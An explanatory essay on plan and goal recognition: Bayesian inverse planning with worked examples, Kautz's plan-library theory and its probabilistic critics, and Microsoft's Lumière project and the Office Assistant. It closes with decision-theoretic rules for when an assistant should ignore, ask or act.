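# Plan Recognition and Bayesian Inverse Planning: Inferring Goals from Actions

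## Goals, plans and how an observer infers them

Plan recognition is the problem of inferring, from a person's actions, what they are trying to achieve and how they plan to do it. Researchers in artificial intelligence and psychology have worked on it since the 1970s, some to build programs that can help people and others to explain how people understand one another. Even ordinary actions can be ambiguous. Schmidt's *Understanding Human Action* points out that someone who hands another person a quarter may be buying something, repaying a loan or helping out. The movement is the same in each case, and only the beliefs and motives that an observer attributes to the giver differ.

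To choose among these readings, the observer needs three things. The first is a list of possible goals, since someone who had never heard of lending could not recognize a repayment. The second is a model of the world, which covers what people can do in a situation and what results. The third is a model of how people choose, because handing over a coin is evidence of a purchase only if people who want to buy things tend to hand over coins.

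*Goal Recognition using Actor-Critic Optimization* (2025) formalizes much the same requirements. It defines a recognition problem as a theory of the domain, a set of possible goals and a set of observations, and requires the goals to be exhaustive and mutually exclusive. Both conditions are hard to meet. The person giving the quarter may be repaying and helping at once, and if the true reason is missing from the list, the observer will choose a wrong one.

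### The problem as psychologists first posed it

The field is usually dated to *The plan recognition problem* (1978), in which Schmidt, Sridharan and Goodson described the task as inferring an actor's goal from a sequence of actions and organising those actions into a plan structure that shows which of them serve which subgoals. The phrase "plan recognition" had already appeared in the title of Schmidt and Sridharan's *Plan Recognition Using a Hypothesize and Revise Paradigm* (1977).

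The BELIEVER system was meant as a theory of how people understand the actions of others, and its developers ran experiments to build it. *Retroactive Recognition of Interleaved Plans for Natural Language Dialogue* (Blaylock, 2001) describes one of them. Subjects read a description of a sequence of actions and were asked at certain points to summarise what the actor was trying to do. They gave a single hypothesis even when the evidence fitted several. When details were missing they kept the hypothesis vague ("John is getting something to eat"), and when a later action ruled it out they proposed another. Most programs written since have instead kept many hypotheses at once, ruling some out as observations arrive.

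BELIEVER compared each observed action with an expected plan that its designers had prepared in advance, much as later systems used a plan library, a hand-written list of the known plans for each goal. When an action did not fit, the program was supposed to generate revised hypotheses and select one. According to Blaylock, the designers neither defined nor implemented the selection step. Probability theory offers a way to choose among the hypotheses by scoring them all on the same scale.

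### Recognising an activity, a goal or a plan

In their conference tutorial *Plan, Activity, and Intent Recognition (PAIR)*, Mirsky, Keren and Geib (2026) count at least three problems that researchers have called plan recognition. Suppose a camera follows a woman who leaves her house and walks to a bakery.

Activity recognition turns noisy video into labels such as "opening a door" and "walking". The main difficulties are the noise and the loose link between movements and activities. Van-Horenbeke and Peer (2021), in *Activity, Plan, and Goal Recognition*, note that one person reaches a high object by standing on tiptoe and another by climbing on a chair, while a raised leg may be part of a ballet or a fight.

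Goal recognition takes an ordered series of such labels and returns the goal that best explains them, here "get bread", sometimes with a probability. Plan recognition returns the goal together with a structure of steps: she has left the house, she is on her way to the shop, and she still has to buy the loaf. This structure is useful to someone who wants to help with the next step, but it is extra work if only a quick guess at the goal is needed.

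Whether something counts as a goal or an action depends on the level of description. In Van-Horenbeke and Peer's version of the bakery trip, "go to bakery" is the goal of a person opening the front door, but it is also one action in the plan to get bread, which may itself be one step towards lunch. A program that labels "go to bakery" is therefore recognising a goal relative to opening the door and an action relative to getting bread.

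Inverse reinforcement learning is closely related to goal recognition, but its output is a reward function, which assigns a number to every combination of state and action. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines its aim as recovering this function from a set of expert demonstrations. The designer can then train a machine to earn that reward. *GRAIL* (2026) contrasts the two methods by their inputs. A goal recogniser sees part of one trajectory and picks from a list of candidate goals, whereas inverse reinforcement learning typically uses full trajectories and has no such list. The two overlap, since a goal is one simple kind of reward (reach this state, and reach it efficiently). They also share a weakness, because several reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal.

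### States, costs and imperfect choices

In inverse planning, the observer models the actor as a roughly rational planner and asks which goal would have led to the observed actions. This requires a formal description of the actor's situation, usually a Markov decision process (MDP). A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment. An *action* is something the actor can do in that state, and the model gives the probability of each state that may follow. A *cost* is the time, effort or money an action takes. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, not on how the actor got there.

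*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) uses golf as an example of an MDP. The state is the current hole, the score, the stroke number and the position of the ball. An action is a choice of club and shot. Where the ball lands is uncertain, more so for difficult shots, and every shot has a cost of 1. In an MDP, the actor can see the state. If the actor sees only part of it and has to act on a belief about the rest, the model is a partially observable MDP (POMDP).

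For a given goal g, a planner can compute C(s, a, g), the expected cost of taking action a in state s and then following the lowest-cost course to g. A perfectly rational actor would always take the action with the lowest C. If an observer assumed such perfection, a single step off the lowest-cost route would have probability zero under the true goal and would rule that goal out for good. In their survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, Albrecht and Stone (2018) note more generally that assuming an agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances simplifies the modelling but leaves no room for the mistakes that people often make.

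The usual remedy is the Boltzmann rule, which lets the actor choose any action but favours cheap ones:

P(a | s, g) = exp(−β · C(s, a, g)) / Σ exp(−β · C(s, a′, g))

The sum in the denominator runs over all the actions a′ open to the actor in state s, so the probabilities add up to one. The inverse temperature, β, sets how reliably the actor picks the best action. At β = 0 the actor chooses at random, and as β grows the probability of the lowest-cost action approaches one. Only differences in cost matter, so adding 10 to the cost of every route changes nothing. Doubling every cost has the same effect as doubling β, so a value of β can't be interpreted without knowing the unit of cost.

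### Bayes' rule for goals

The Boltzmann rule runs from goals to actions, and the observer needs to go the other way. Bayes' rule does this:

P(g | a₁, …, aₙ) ∝ P(g) × P(a₁ | s₁, g) × … × P(aₙ | sₙ, g)

P(g) is the *goal prior*, the probability of goal g before the actor acts. The product of the remaining terms is the *likelihood*, the probability that someone with goal g would have made these choices. The terms can be multiplied because, once the goal is fixed, each choice depends only on the state in which the actor makes it. The left side is the *posterior*, the probability of the goal given the actions. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the observer computes the right side for every goal on the list and divides each result by the total.

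An action changes the posterior only if it is more probable under some goals than others. Baker and colleagues imagine a head chef who sends a line cook for two raw eggs, which could be for a frittata or a soufflé. If the errand is equally probable under both goals, the likelihoods cancel and the observer's beliefs don't change. If the kitchen makes three soufflés for every frittata, the observer can give the soufflé a probability of 0.75, but that figure comes entirely from the prior.

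### A worked example

An actor at a junction can step north or east, and an observer thinks goals A and B are equally likely. If the actor wants A, the best route that starts north costs 4 and the best that starts east costs 6. For B, the costs are swapped. The actor steps north.

With β = 1, the probability of that step under goal A is exp(−4) / (exp(−4) + exp(−6)) ≈ 0.88, and under goal B it is 0.12. The priors are equal, so the posterior for A is 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.12) = 0.88. If the actor then faces a second choice with the same costs and steps north again, the likelihoods multiply and the posterior for A rises to 0.98.

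If the observer assumes the actor is less careful, with β = 0.25, a step north has probability 0.62 under A and 0.38 under B. The posterior for A then rises only to 0.62 after one step and 0.73 after two.

| Assumed β | Probability of A after one step north | After two steps north |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.998 | above 0.999 |

Each step north multiplies the odds of A against B by exp(2β), where 2 is the difference in cost between the two routes, and the whole table follows from this factor. It is about 7.4 for the careful actor (β = 1) and about 1.6 for the careless actor (β = 0.25), so four steps from the careless actor give the observer as much evidence as one from the careful actor. A step north followed by a step east at the same costs returns the odds to their starting value for any β.

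The result also depends on the prior. If the observer had started with A at only 0.1, one step north at β = 1 would raise it to 0.45, and B would still be more likely. A second step would raise A to 0.86. At β = 0.25, the two steps together would raise A to only 0.23, so the observer could infer different goals from the same walk depending on what they believe about the walker.

This matters because β is an assumption, and an observer can get it wrong. Suppose that the goals are equally common and the actor's β is 0.25, but the observer assumes it is 1. After two steps north, the observer will be 98 percent sure that the goal is A, but A will be the goal in only 73 percent of such cases. It is also not obvious how the observer could correct the mistake by watching, because a clumsy step towards B looks the same as a sensible step towards A.

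Too low a value causes a different problem. As Baker and colleagues explain, a high β fits people who take the shortest path very well and erratic movement very badly, while a low β fits nearly everything moderately well but nothing closely. Their paper opens with a woman who walks down a street, pauses, turns and runs back the other way. An observer who assumes she is erratic has no need to explain the turn and learns little from it. An observer who assumes she is efficient has to find a goal that makes the turn sensible. Perhaps she changed her mind about where she was going, or had just dropped a letter in a mailbox and was rushing to her next errand. The observer can consider these explanations only if the list of possible goals includes goals that change or errands on the way, so the assumption about rationality and the list of goals have to be judged together.

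### Why an assistant needs to infer goals

An assistant is supposed to advance the goals of a person, called its principal, and principals rarely state everything they want. Blaylock gives the example of a person who asks a robot, "Do you have a watch?" If the person has just glanced at his bare wrist, the robot should tell him the time. If he has been arguing with a friend about the kind of watch robots wear, it should tell him the make. If he and the robot are trapped in a burning room and he has picked up duct tape and a pencil, he is looking for parts for an escape device, and the robot need only say yes. The question is the same in all three cases, so the robot has to infer the rest of his goal from what he was doing just before he asked.

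An observer can sometimes infer a person's goal from actions alone, without any words. Mirsky and colleagues adapt an example from Levine and Williams in which a robot helps Alice make breakfast. She wants either coffee, which requires a mug and ground beans, or juice, which requires a glass and pressed oranges. If she reaches for a mug, the robot can infer that she wants coffee and start grinding the beans without being asked.

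A speaker usually wants the hearer to grasp the plan and chooses words to make it clear, which researchers call intended recognition. Alice may not be thinking of the robot, and inferring her goal by watching her is called keyhole recognition. This difference affects the mathematics. The Boltzmann rule above suits Alice because it makes her choice depend only on the cost of reaching her goal.

The value of β also affects when the robot should act. Suppose the robot starts from even odds, waits until it is 90 percent sure of Alice's goal, and gets as much evidence from each of her movements as the observer at the junction got from a step north. With β = 1, it would start grinding after two movements. With β = 0.25, it would wait for five, and by then Alice may well have ground the beans herself.

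## Kautz's cooking example: recognition from a library of plans

The robot that watched Alice make breakfast could infer her drink because it had a list of drinks and the steps for making each one. Kautz and Allen (1986), in *Generalized Plan Recognition*, formalized this kind of reasoning as finding the smallest set of top-level plans that accounts for every observed action. Kautz (1991) developed the full theory in *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation*. His main example is a kitchen where an observer has the same cookbook as the cook and receives reports of the cook's actions, which may have gaps.

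### The cookbook

The cookbook is a plan library with two kinds of link. An "is a" link joins an action to a more general one, so making spaghetti marinara is a way of making a pasta dish, which is a way of preparing a meal. A "has part" link joins an action to its steps. Every pasta dish has at least three, which are making noodles, making sauce and boiling the noodles. Particular dishes narrow these down:

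| Dish | Kind | Noodles | Sauce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaghetti marinara | Pasta | Spaghetti | Marinara |
| Spaghetti pesto | Pasta | Spaghetti | Pesto |
| Fettuccine Alfredo | Pasta | Fettuccine | Alfredo |
| Chicken marinara | Meat | None | Marinara |

The library also includes constraints. The cook must boil the same noodles they made, and must be in the kitchen and good with their hands. If the observer knows that Joe is clumsy, the observer can rule out every pasta dish as an explanation of his actions.

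Suppose the observer first learns that the cook is making marinara sauce. Two dishes use it, spaghetti marinara and chicken marinara, so the observer can't yet tell which one the cook is making. Both are meals, so the observer can conclude that the cook is preparing a meal.

The observer then learns that the cook is making noodles, a step in all three pasta dishes. If the sauce and the noodles are for the same dish, it must be spaghetti marinara, the only dish that uses both. The observer can now predict that the noodles will be spaghetti and that the cook will boil them.

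### What makes this a deduction

None of this follows from the cookbook alone. According to the cookbook, spaghetti marinara requires marinara sauce, but this doesn't imply that anyone making the sauce is making one of the listed dishes. Kautz adds assumptions that let the observer reason backwards from steps to plans.

Two of these assumptions are about categories. The first is that the listed kinds of a thing are its only kinds, so a sauce that is neither pesto nor Alfredo must be marinara. The second is that categories don't overlap unless the library contains something that belongs to both. The noodles therefore rule out chicken marinara, because a pasta dish can't also be a meat dish. If someone added meat ravioli to the cookbook, the observer could no longer assume that pasta dishes and meat dishes are separate.

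The most important assumption is that every action is either a top-level plan, done for its own sake, or a step in one. In this cookbook only pasta dishes involve boiling, so an observer who sees the cook boil something concludes that the cook is making pasta. If the cook were boiling an egg, the observer would be wrong and could not find out.

Finally, the observer assumes that the actor is pursuing as few top-level plans as the observations allow. Without this assumption, the sauce could be for chicken and the noodles for pesto. The observer starts by assuming one plan and moves to two only if that leads to a contradiction. Kautz's example is a computer user who copies the file *foo* to *bar*, copies *jack* to *sprat* and then deletes *foo*. The library has two top-level plans. A user can rename a file by copying it and deleting the original, or modify a file by making a backup, editing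 the original and deleting the backup. One plan can't contain both copies, so there must be two. Deleting *foo* fits only the plan to rename it as *bar*. The user could still be planning either to rename *jack* or to modify it.

The conclusions follow from these assumptions by ordinary logic, so they are certain if the assumptions are true. The observer doesn't need costs or β. The actor doesn't have to be efficient, because a roundabout recipe counts as much as a quick one if both are in the book. But the actor does have to follow a listed recipe without mistakes, which is also a strong requirement.

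### When the smallest explanation is far-fetched

Kautz gives another small library with four top-level plans. Hunting requires getting a gun and going to the woods. Robbing a bank requires getting a gun and going to the bank. Cashing a check requires only going to the bank, and hiking only going to the woods. If someone gets a gun, the observer concludes that they are hunting or robbing a bank, and has no grounds for preferring either. If the person then goes to a bank, the observer concludes it is a robbery, because that one plan explains both actions, while the innocent explanation requires two plans, hunting and cashing a check.

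Most people would want to know how common bank robbery is. Suppose that on a given day 1 person in 100 goes hunting, 1 in 20 cashes a check and 1 in 100,000 robs a bank. If we have seen only the gun, hunting is a thousand times as likely as robbery. If hunting and cashing checks are independent, the probability of someone doing both is 1 in 2,000, so even after we see the trip to the bank, that explanation is still fifty times as likely as robbery.

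Charniak and Goldman pressed this objection in the early 1990s. *A New Model of Plan Recognition* (Goldman, Geib and Miller, 2013; first published in 1999) later restated it. Choosing the smallest cover ignores how likely each plan was beforehand, so it can't rank two explanations of the same size. Bayesian inference can rank them, and it also explains why small explanations are appealing. Each extra plan multiplies the probability by a number below one, so when plans are about equally common, the explanation with fewer plans is more probable.

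Kautz accepted that this was a major strength of the probabilistic approach, but he had a practical concern. A library with variables that can stand for any file or any supermarket describes an unlimited number of plans, and a program that reasons with probabilities has to select which of them to represent.

### A network for each story

Charniak and Goldman (1991), in *A Probabilistic Model of Plan Recognition*, dealt with this by building a new model for each case. Their system uses rules and a knowledge base of general facts to construct a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain statements in which arrows run from each statement to those that depend on it. For a story about a man who gets a gun and goes to a bank, the network would contain hunting, robbing the bank and cashing a check as possible plans, with arrows from each plan to the actions it would explain. A standard algorithm then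 computes the probability of each plan given the actions in the story.

Each plan at the top of the network needs a prior probability, and every other statement needs a table giving its probability for each combination of truth values of the statements it depends on. A story doesn't contain figures such as how often people rob banks, so whoever writes the knowledge base has to supply them, and the conclusions depend on their accuracy.

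The right probabilities also depend on whether the observer is reading a story or watching real events. People jump to conclusions more readily in stories than in life. Charniak and Goldman (1989), in *Plan Recognition in Stories and in Life*, traced this difference to a single parameter of the network and explained why its value should differ between the two settings. Writers tend to mention things because they are relevant, so a gun in a story is stronger evidence of a plan than a gun noticed in real life. An observer who used the story value in real life would suspect far too many people.

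### Plans as grammar

Recognizing a plan from actions is similar to parsing, or working out the structure of a sentence. Vilain (1990) used this similarity to study how hard plan recognition is, by translating restricted versions of Kautz and Allen's problem into parsing. The observed actions become the words, and the goal becomes the whole sentence. Just as a grammar rule breaks a sentence into a noun phrase and a verb phrase, a plan rule breaks a pasta dish into noodles, sauce and boiling. If there are two ways to reach a goal, the grammar has two rules for the same symbol.

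If the steps of every plan come in a fixed order and the actor finishes one plan before starting the next, the library is a context-free grammar. Programs can parse input with such a grammar in polynomial time, meaning the work grows as a fixed power of the input's length. An action the observer missed corresponds to a missing word. Ramírez and Geffner (2016), in *Heuristics for Planning, Plan Recognition and Parsing*, tested a program on a small English grammar. It found a structure for "Jack my cookie", which has no verb, but rejected "the boy under the hill with my cookie ran" because the grammar could not produce those words in that order.

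Real plans break both conditions. If a plan has ten steps that the actor can take in any order, a context-free grammar needs a separate rule for each of the 3,628,800 possible orders. Interleaving is a bigger problem, because the words of a phrase must be adjacent in such a grammar, but a cook may chop onions for a soup, whisk eggs for a dessert and then go back to the soup.

Kautz's theory allows interleaving, but this makes recognition harder to compute. There can be as many as 2ⁿ ways of grouping n observed actions into plans, which is more than a million for 20 actions. Even testing whether a given number of plans is consistent with the observations is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. His programs therefore compute only some of the theory's conclusions. As a shortcut, he suggested assuming that each new action continues the plan whose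 steps the observer saw most recently, unless that is impossible. The number of groupings then grows only in proportion to n. By his account, every earlier system had used some version of this rule.

### Recognition as a model of someone at work

Goldman and colleagues approached interleaving by modelling how a person carries out plans. The person first chooses a set of goals and a method for each. These choices determine the *pending set*, the actions the person could take next. Once the person takes one of them, that action is removed from the set and any steps it enables are added. The set can contain steps from several plans at once, so interleaving needs no special treatment.

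In their example, a space station operator can increase the power supply by opening a panel and starting a generator. One method of raising the oxygen level takes the same two steps and then a third, starting the oxygen generator. If the operator has done only the two shared steps, choosing the smallest cover leaves the two goals tied, however much time passes. In the pending-set model, the tie breaks if the operator doesn't go on to take the third step.

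Suppose the two goals were equally likely and the operator also wants to warm the station, which means checking the temperature and then turning up the thermostat. If the other goal is power, checking the temperature is the only action available, so its probability is 1. If the other goal is oxygen, the operator could start the oxygen generator instead, so the probability is one half. The same probabilities apply to turning up the thermostat. Because the operator has taken both actions without starting the generator, the odds are now four to one in favour of power.

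Geib and Goldman's Probabilistic Hostile Agent Task Tracker (PHATT, 2009) is an algorithm built on this idea. It generates every explanation of the observed actions and scores each one by multiplying the goal priors, the probabilities of the chosen methods and the probability of picking each action from its pending set. The probability of a goal is the total score of the explanations that include it, divided by the total score of all explanations. PHATT gives the observer better answers, but it doesn't remove the computational burden that Kautz described, because the number of explanations can still grow exponentially when many plans share steps.

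### Adding probabilities to hierarchical planning

Hierarchical task networks are a richer kind of library. They break goals into steps as a cookbook does, but also specify what must be true before each basic action and what the action changes, so a planner can fill in steps the observer missed. Höller and colleagues built a recogniser for them in 2018, but it only accepts or rejects each goal. Zhang, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition*, compute probabilities instead. They model an actor who breaks the goal into steps, favouring methods that take less effort by the Boltzmann rule, and then takes the available steps in random order. The observer sees some of these actions and doesn't know how far through the plan the actor has got.

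Summing over every possible plan would take too long, so the program compares two plans for each goal, the best one that fits the observations and the best one overall. Suppose that goal A has plans with costs of 4 and 8, goal B has a single plan with a cost of 9, and the observations rule out the plan with a cost of 4. A recogniser that looks for the lowest-cost remaining plan chooses A. But someone who wanted A would have passed up a plan with half the cost, whereas someone who wanted B would be following the only plan, as expected. In a simplified version of the framework that uses only costs, with β = 1 and equal priors, B gets a probability of 0.98.

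The researchers tested the framework on a kitchen with more than 1,000 possible menus, against Höller and colleagues' recogniser. The program drew up a shortlist of at most five menus and then ranked them. These are the results when the observer sees every action up to a given point in the plan:

| Share of plan observed | Correct menu ranked first by Zhang and colleagues | Correct menu chosen by the 2018 recogniser | Correct menu on the shortlist |
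|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.5% | 6.0% | 22.3% |
| 40% | 44.0% | 32.6% | 72.9% |
| 60% | 75.5% | 80.9% | 99.8% |
| 80% | 80.3% | 91.5% | 100% |

The probabilities help early on but hurt later. At 20 percent the main problem is the shortlist, which omits the correct menu more than three-quarters of the time. By 80 percent the shortlist always includes it, but the framework ranks another menu first in about a fifth of cases. The simplified version is right 91.3 percent of the time at that stage, almost the same as the older recogniser, so the loss seems to come from the more detailed model of how the cook chooses and orders the steps. When the observer also misses some of the actions, the gap at 80 percent widens to 66 against 86.

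The framework is also meant to tolerate irrelevant actions. If a cook making soup picks up a plate, and no soup recipe includes that step, the 2018 recogniser rejects soup altogether, while the new one in theory only lowers the probability of soup. This requires a planner that can insert extra actions into a recipe, which existing planners do only under restrictions. Without such a planner, the program still can't evaluate soup as a goal.

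### Where a library is enough

Plan libraries work best where procedures are already written down. Goldman and colleagues wanted to assist operators who manage crises in industrial plants, where staff follow set procedures. Even there, they found it unrealistic to require that every action serve a larger plan, since operators with nothing else to do often glance at the readings. An assistant that acts must also keep track of its own actions, because a panel it opened itself is not evidence of what the operator wants.

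New plans are a harder problem. Ramírez and Geffner wrote a library of simulated football tactics in which the sequence "run forward, kick" was part of a plan. No plan accounted for "run forward, turn to player, kick", although it sounds like an ordinary pass. Whoever writes a library has to foresee every such variation, because the observer treats any missing ones as impossible.

Mistakes cause similar trouble. Kautz suggested adding a top-level event called Error that could account for any single action. This keeps the observer from getting stuck, but one error then explains a single action as simply as one dish does, so an observer who hears only about the marinara sauce can no longer be sure the cook is preparing a meal. The observer also loses evidence by attributing a mistake to Error. A cook who puts salt instead of sugar in cake batter is still making a cake, but the salt no longer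 helps the observer infer that.

A planner can replace the hand-written recipes by working out plans from a description of what each action does, which helps the observer recognize new plans. The observer still needs a list of goals, and better recipes for the listed dishes won't help if the cook is making a dish that isn't on the list.

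## Microsoft's Lumière: guessing what an Office user needs

Kautz's cook takes only steps that belong to some recipe. Someone working on a spreadsheet also hunts through menus, undoes things and stops to think, and a system that relies on a plan library would have to treat most of this as error. The Lumière project, which Microsoft Research began in 1993, treated it as evidence that the person was stuck. In *The Lumière Project* (1998), Horvitz, Breese and colleagues describe a prototype for Excel that inferred what help a user needed and when to offer it. They distinguish a user's goals from the user's needs. Goals are the tasks the user is working on, and needs are the information or automated actions that would make those tasks quicker or easier, so a user can have an obvious goal and need no help with it.

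### Experts behind the screen

The team first wanted to know how well people could guess what a user needed. With psychologists at Microsoft's usability laboratory, they gave spreadsheet tasks to subjects with varying experience of Excel and told them that an experimental help system would follow their work and occasionally guess how to help. The advice actually came from experts in another room, who didn't know what the tasks were. They watched a copy of the subject's screen and typed suggestions that appeared on a second monitor.

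The experts could work out what users wanted, but they found it hard. They were sometimes confused for a while before the goal became clear, and they were usually unsure which help was worth giving. Bad advice was harmful. Users read it carefully and often began experimenting with the features it mentioned. The expert took this as confirmation of the guess and gave more advice in the same direction.

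An action is evidence of a goal only if the goal caused it, but here the experts' advice had caused the action. With practice, the experts became more cautious, offering advice less readily, phrasing it conditionally ("if you are trying to do x, then...") and breaking it into small steps.

### From mouse clicks to needs

The studies also showed that users in difficulty searched through several menus, lingered on one part of a document, paused suddenly after a burst of activity, undid what they had just done, or took a long route when a shortcut existed. Excel didn't report any of this directly, so the researchers worked with its developers on a special version that reported simple events, such as opening a dialog box or selecting a chart, and wrote a small language for combining them. A designer could use it to define an event such as "the user scrolled and then did nothing for t seconds",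 and could adjust t to the user's usual pace.

These events fed a Bayesian network, the kind of model that Charniak and Goldman built for stories. In one part of the network, a user's expertise and the difficulty of the task affect whether the user would welcome help. A user who would welcome it is more likely to pause and to search the menus. Distraction also causes pauses, so a pause alone is weak evidence that the user would welcome help.

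Invented figures show how the evidence combines. Suppose a user needs help at 10 percent of moments, and pauses at 60 percent of those moments and 20 percent of the others. After a pause, the probability that the user needs help is 0.25. Suppose also that the user has recently searched the menus at 50 percent of the moments when they need help and 5 percent of the others. If the two signs are independent given whether the user needs help, seeing both raises the probability to 0.77.

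Multiplying likelihoods assumes that the goal stays the same, but a user may finish a chart and move on to printing. A full model would let the goal change from one moment to the next, which requires much more computation. The team used a simpler method that gives old evidence less weight. Each observation keeps its full weight for a set time or number of actions, called its horizon. After that, its probability under each goal moves towards the probability of not observing it. Experts set the horizons and the rate of decay, which is sometimes expressed as a half-life counted in user actions.

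Suppose the evidence from the menu search starts to fade at once, with a half-life of six actions, while the evidence from the pause has not yet started to fade. The probability that the user needs help falls from 0.77 just after the search to 0.35 three actions later and 0.25 after six. It eventually reaches 0.15, because not searching the menus is mild evidence that the user doesn't need help.

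### What reached Office 97

The Excel prototype covered about 40 kinds of problem. It also estimated the probability that the user would welcome help at that moment, and opened a small window when this probability passed a threshold the user had set. The window contained a "volume control" for changing the threshold. If the user ignored the window, it closed with a brief apology.

The Office Assistant, an animated character that shipped with Office 97, used only some of this:

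| | Excel prototype | Office Assistant in Office 97 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | About 40 problems | Up to thousands of goals in each program |
| Evidence from actions | Combinations of events over time | A few simple, recent actions |
| User's expertise | Stored profile | Not used |
| Typed questions | Combined with evidence from actions | Analysed separately |
| Bayesian inference about needs | Could trigger help unasked | Available only on request |

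Horvitz writes in *Lumiere Project*, an account on his own website, that the Office team used a fairly simple rule-based system instead of the Bayesian method to bring the Assistant forward with unrequested tips. When he and his colleagues heard of the plan, they worried that this would distract users. They hoped that later versions would use the Bayesian method to decide when to interrupt, with windows that users could ignore without having to close them.

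### A right guess and an unwelcome offer

The best-known complaint about the Office Assistant concerns its offer to help write letters. Steven Sinofsky, who worked on Office at the time, describes it in the chapter on Clippy in *Hardcore Software*, his history of the period. If a user opened a new document in Word, typed "Dear" and a name, and pressed return, the Assistant appeared, said they seemed to be writing a letter, and offered to help. Sinofsky regards this as the decisive mistake. Users who accepted got a complicated series of forms, and most of the options went unused.

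The inference about the goal was correct, since someone who types "Dear" and a name is usually writing a letter. The mistake was acting on it, because most people can write a letter without help. Even if the probability that the user was writing a letter was 0.95, the probability that they wanted help may have been 0.1.

Sinofsky also thinks the Bayesian approach was inadequate at the time, because Office had too many commands for a program to judge reliably when help would be useful. He recalls, with some hurt, that the Microsoft researcher behind the Bayesian technology later told *The Economist* that the Assistant failed because Office had used too little of the technology. The Assistant's failure is weak evidence against Lumière's way of deciding when to interrupt, because Office 97 didn't use the Bayesian model for that. But Horvitz and colleagues gave no figures for how often their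 prototype guessed right, and success with 40 problems wouldn't guarantee success with thousands.

The character also put people off. The team used it for ordinary messages, such as asking whether to save a file, so users saw it even when the software wasn't guessing what they needed. In an earlier post on Microsoft's site, *More about learning from the past*, Sinofsky says that reviewers almost universally panned the Assistant, perhaps because it reminded them of Microsoft Bob, an unsuccessful product with cartoon guides. Some users still wrote in to say they loved it. These are the recollections of people who built the software, and they don't show how many users objected to the timing, the advice or the paper clip.

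### When to ignore, ask or act

Horvitz set out a general rule for such decisions in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). In a mixed-initiative system, both the user and the program can start an action. His example, LookOut, read the email a user had opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It then chose between doing nothing, asking the user, and opening the calendar with a draft appointment.

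The rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which depends on the probability of the goal and on the value of each outcome. The values below are illustrative and are not Horvitz's:

| | User has the goal | User doesn't have the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | −1 |
| Ask | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 0 |

Doing nothing is worth 0.4 when the goal is present because the user can still open the calendar by hand. If p is the probability of the goal, the expected utilities are:

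- Act: p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1
- Ask: 0.7p − 0.2(1 − p) = 0.9p − 0.2
- Do nothing: 0.4p

Asking is better than doing nothing when 0.9p − 0.2 > 0.4p, which means p > 0.40. Acting is better than asking when 2p − 1 > 0.9p − 0.2, which means p > 0.73. The assistant should therefore do nothing below 0.40, ask between 0.40 and 0.73, and act above 0.73. If needing help counts as the goal, the assistant should leave the user who only paused (0.25) alone and help the user who had also just searched the menus (0.77).

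Each threshold has the same form. It is the loss from the bolder option when the goal is absent, divided by that loss plus the gain when the goal is present. For asking rather than doing nothing, the loss is 0.2 and the gain is 0.3, which gives 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.40. Changing one value at a time shows how much the thresholds depend on the costs:

| Change to the values | Do nothing | Ask | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
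| None | Below 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.73 | Above 0.73 |
| Unwanted action costs 2, because the user is concentrating | Below 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.86 | Above 0.86 |
| Doing nothing is worth only 0.1 when the goal is present, because the user is in a hurry | Below 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.73 | Above 0.73 |
| Unwanted question costs 0.5 | Below 0.625 | Never | Above 0.625 |
| Unwanted action costs only 0.3 | Below 0.33 | Never | Above 0.33 |

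The last row explains much of Horvitz's advice on design. If a wrong guess is easy to dismiss, the assistant can act on weaker evidence without asking the user first. When LookOut couldn't identify a date and time in a message, it showed a suitable week of the calendar and let the user choose.

An assistant needs sound utilities as well as correct probabilities, because the same probability can justify acting in one row of the table and silence in another. If a designer assumes that an unwanted action does the user no harm, acting has an expected utility of p, which is higher than that of the other two options whenever p is above zero. The assistant would then interrupt at every opportunity, however accurate its estimates were.

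Horvitz let users set LookOut's utilities or thresholds themselves. He also measured how long people read a message before opening the calendar, and found that they took longer over longer messages, up to a point. LookOut used this to delay its offers, since even a welcome offer is a nuisance while the user is still reading.

### Recent tests of cost-based thresholds

Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, tested a threshold of this kind on an assistant built from a language model. The program estimates the probability that the user needs help and the probability that the user would accept an offer. It speaks only if the second is at least

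C_FA / (C_FA + p_need × C_FN)

where C_FA is the cost of a false alarm, C_FN is the cost of missing a chance to help, and p_need is the probability of need. If the costs are equal and the need is certain, the program requires a 0.5 chance of acceptance. If the probability of need is only 0.25, it requires 0.8.

The researchers used 233 recorded sequences of people coding, writing and going about daily life. Of the offers their program made, 22.9 percent were unwanted, compared with 50.2 percent for an earlier assistant. The program caught nearly 99 percent of the moments when people wanted help. Part of the improvement came from a newer language model. Before any special training, 26.7 percent of that model's offers were unwanted, but it missed about a quarter of the chances to help.

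The cost-based rule did badly when the probabilities were unreliable. On the untrained model, it scored 70.3 on F1, a measure out of 100 that rewards both catching the right moments and avoiding the wrong ones. A fixed threshold of 0.5 scored 80.7, and a version of the rule that ignored the probability of need scored 46.8. With the trained model and corrected probabilities, the cost-based rule scored 86.6, though this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the rule from that of the training. The raters were three language models, which agreed with a panel of seven volunteers on 89 percent of a sample. The experiment didn't interrupt anyone during real work, so it couldn't measure how much harm a false alarm does.

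Horvitz's rule also needs a value for asking, which depends on what the answer might change. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, have a language model estimate it. The model lists the user's possible intentions with their probabilities, generates possible answers to a question, and estimates how much an answer would improve its final choice on average. It asks only if this gain exceeds a penalty for asking, which the researchers set themselves. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions across guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and shopping.

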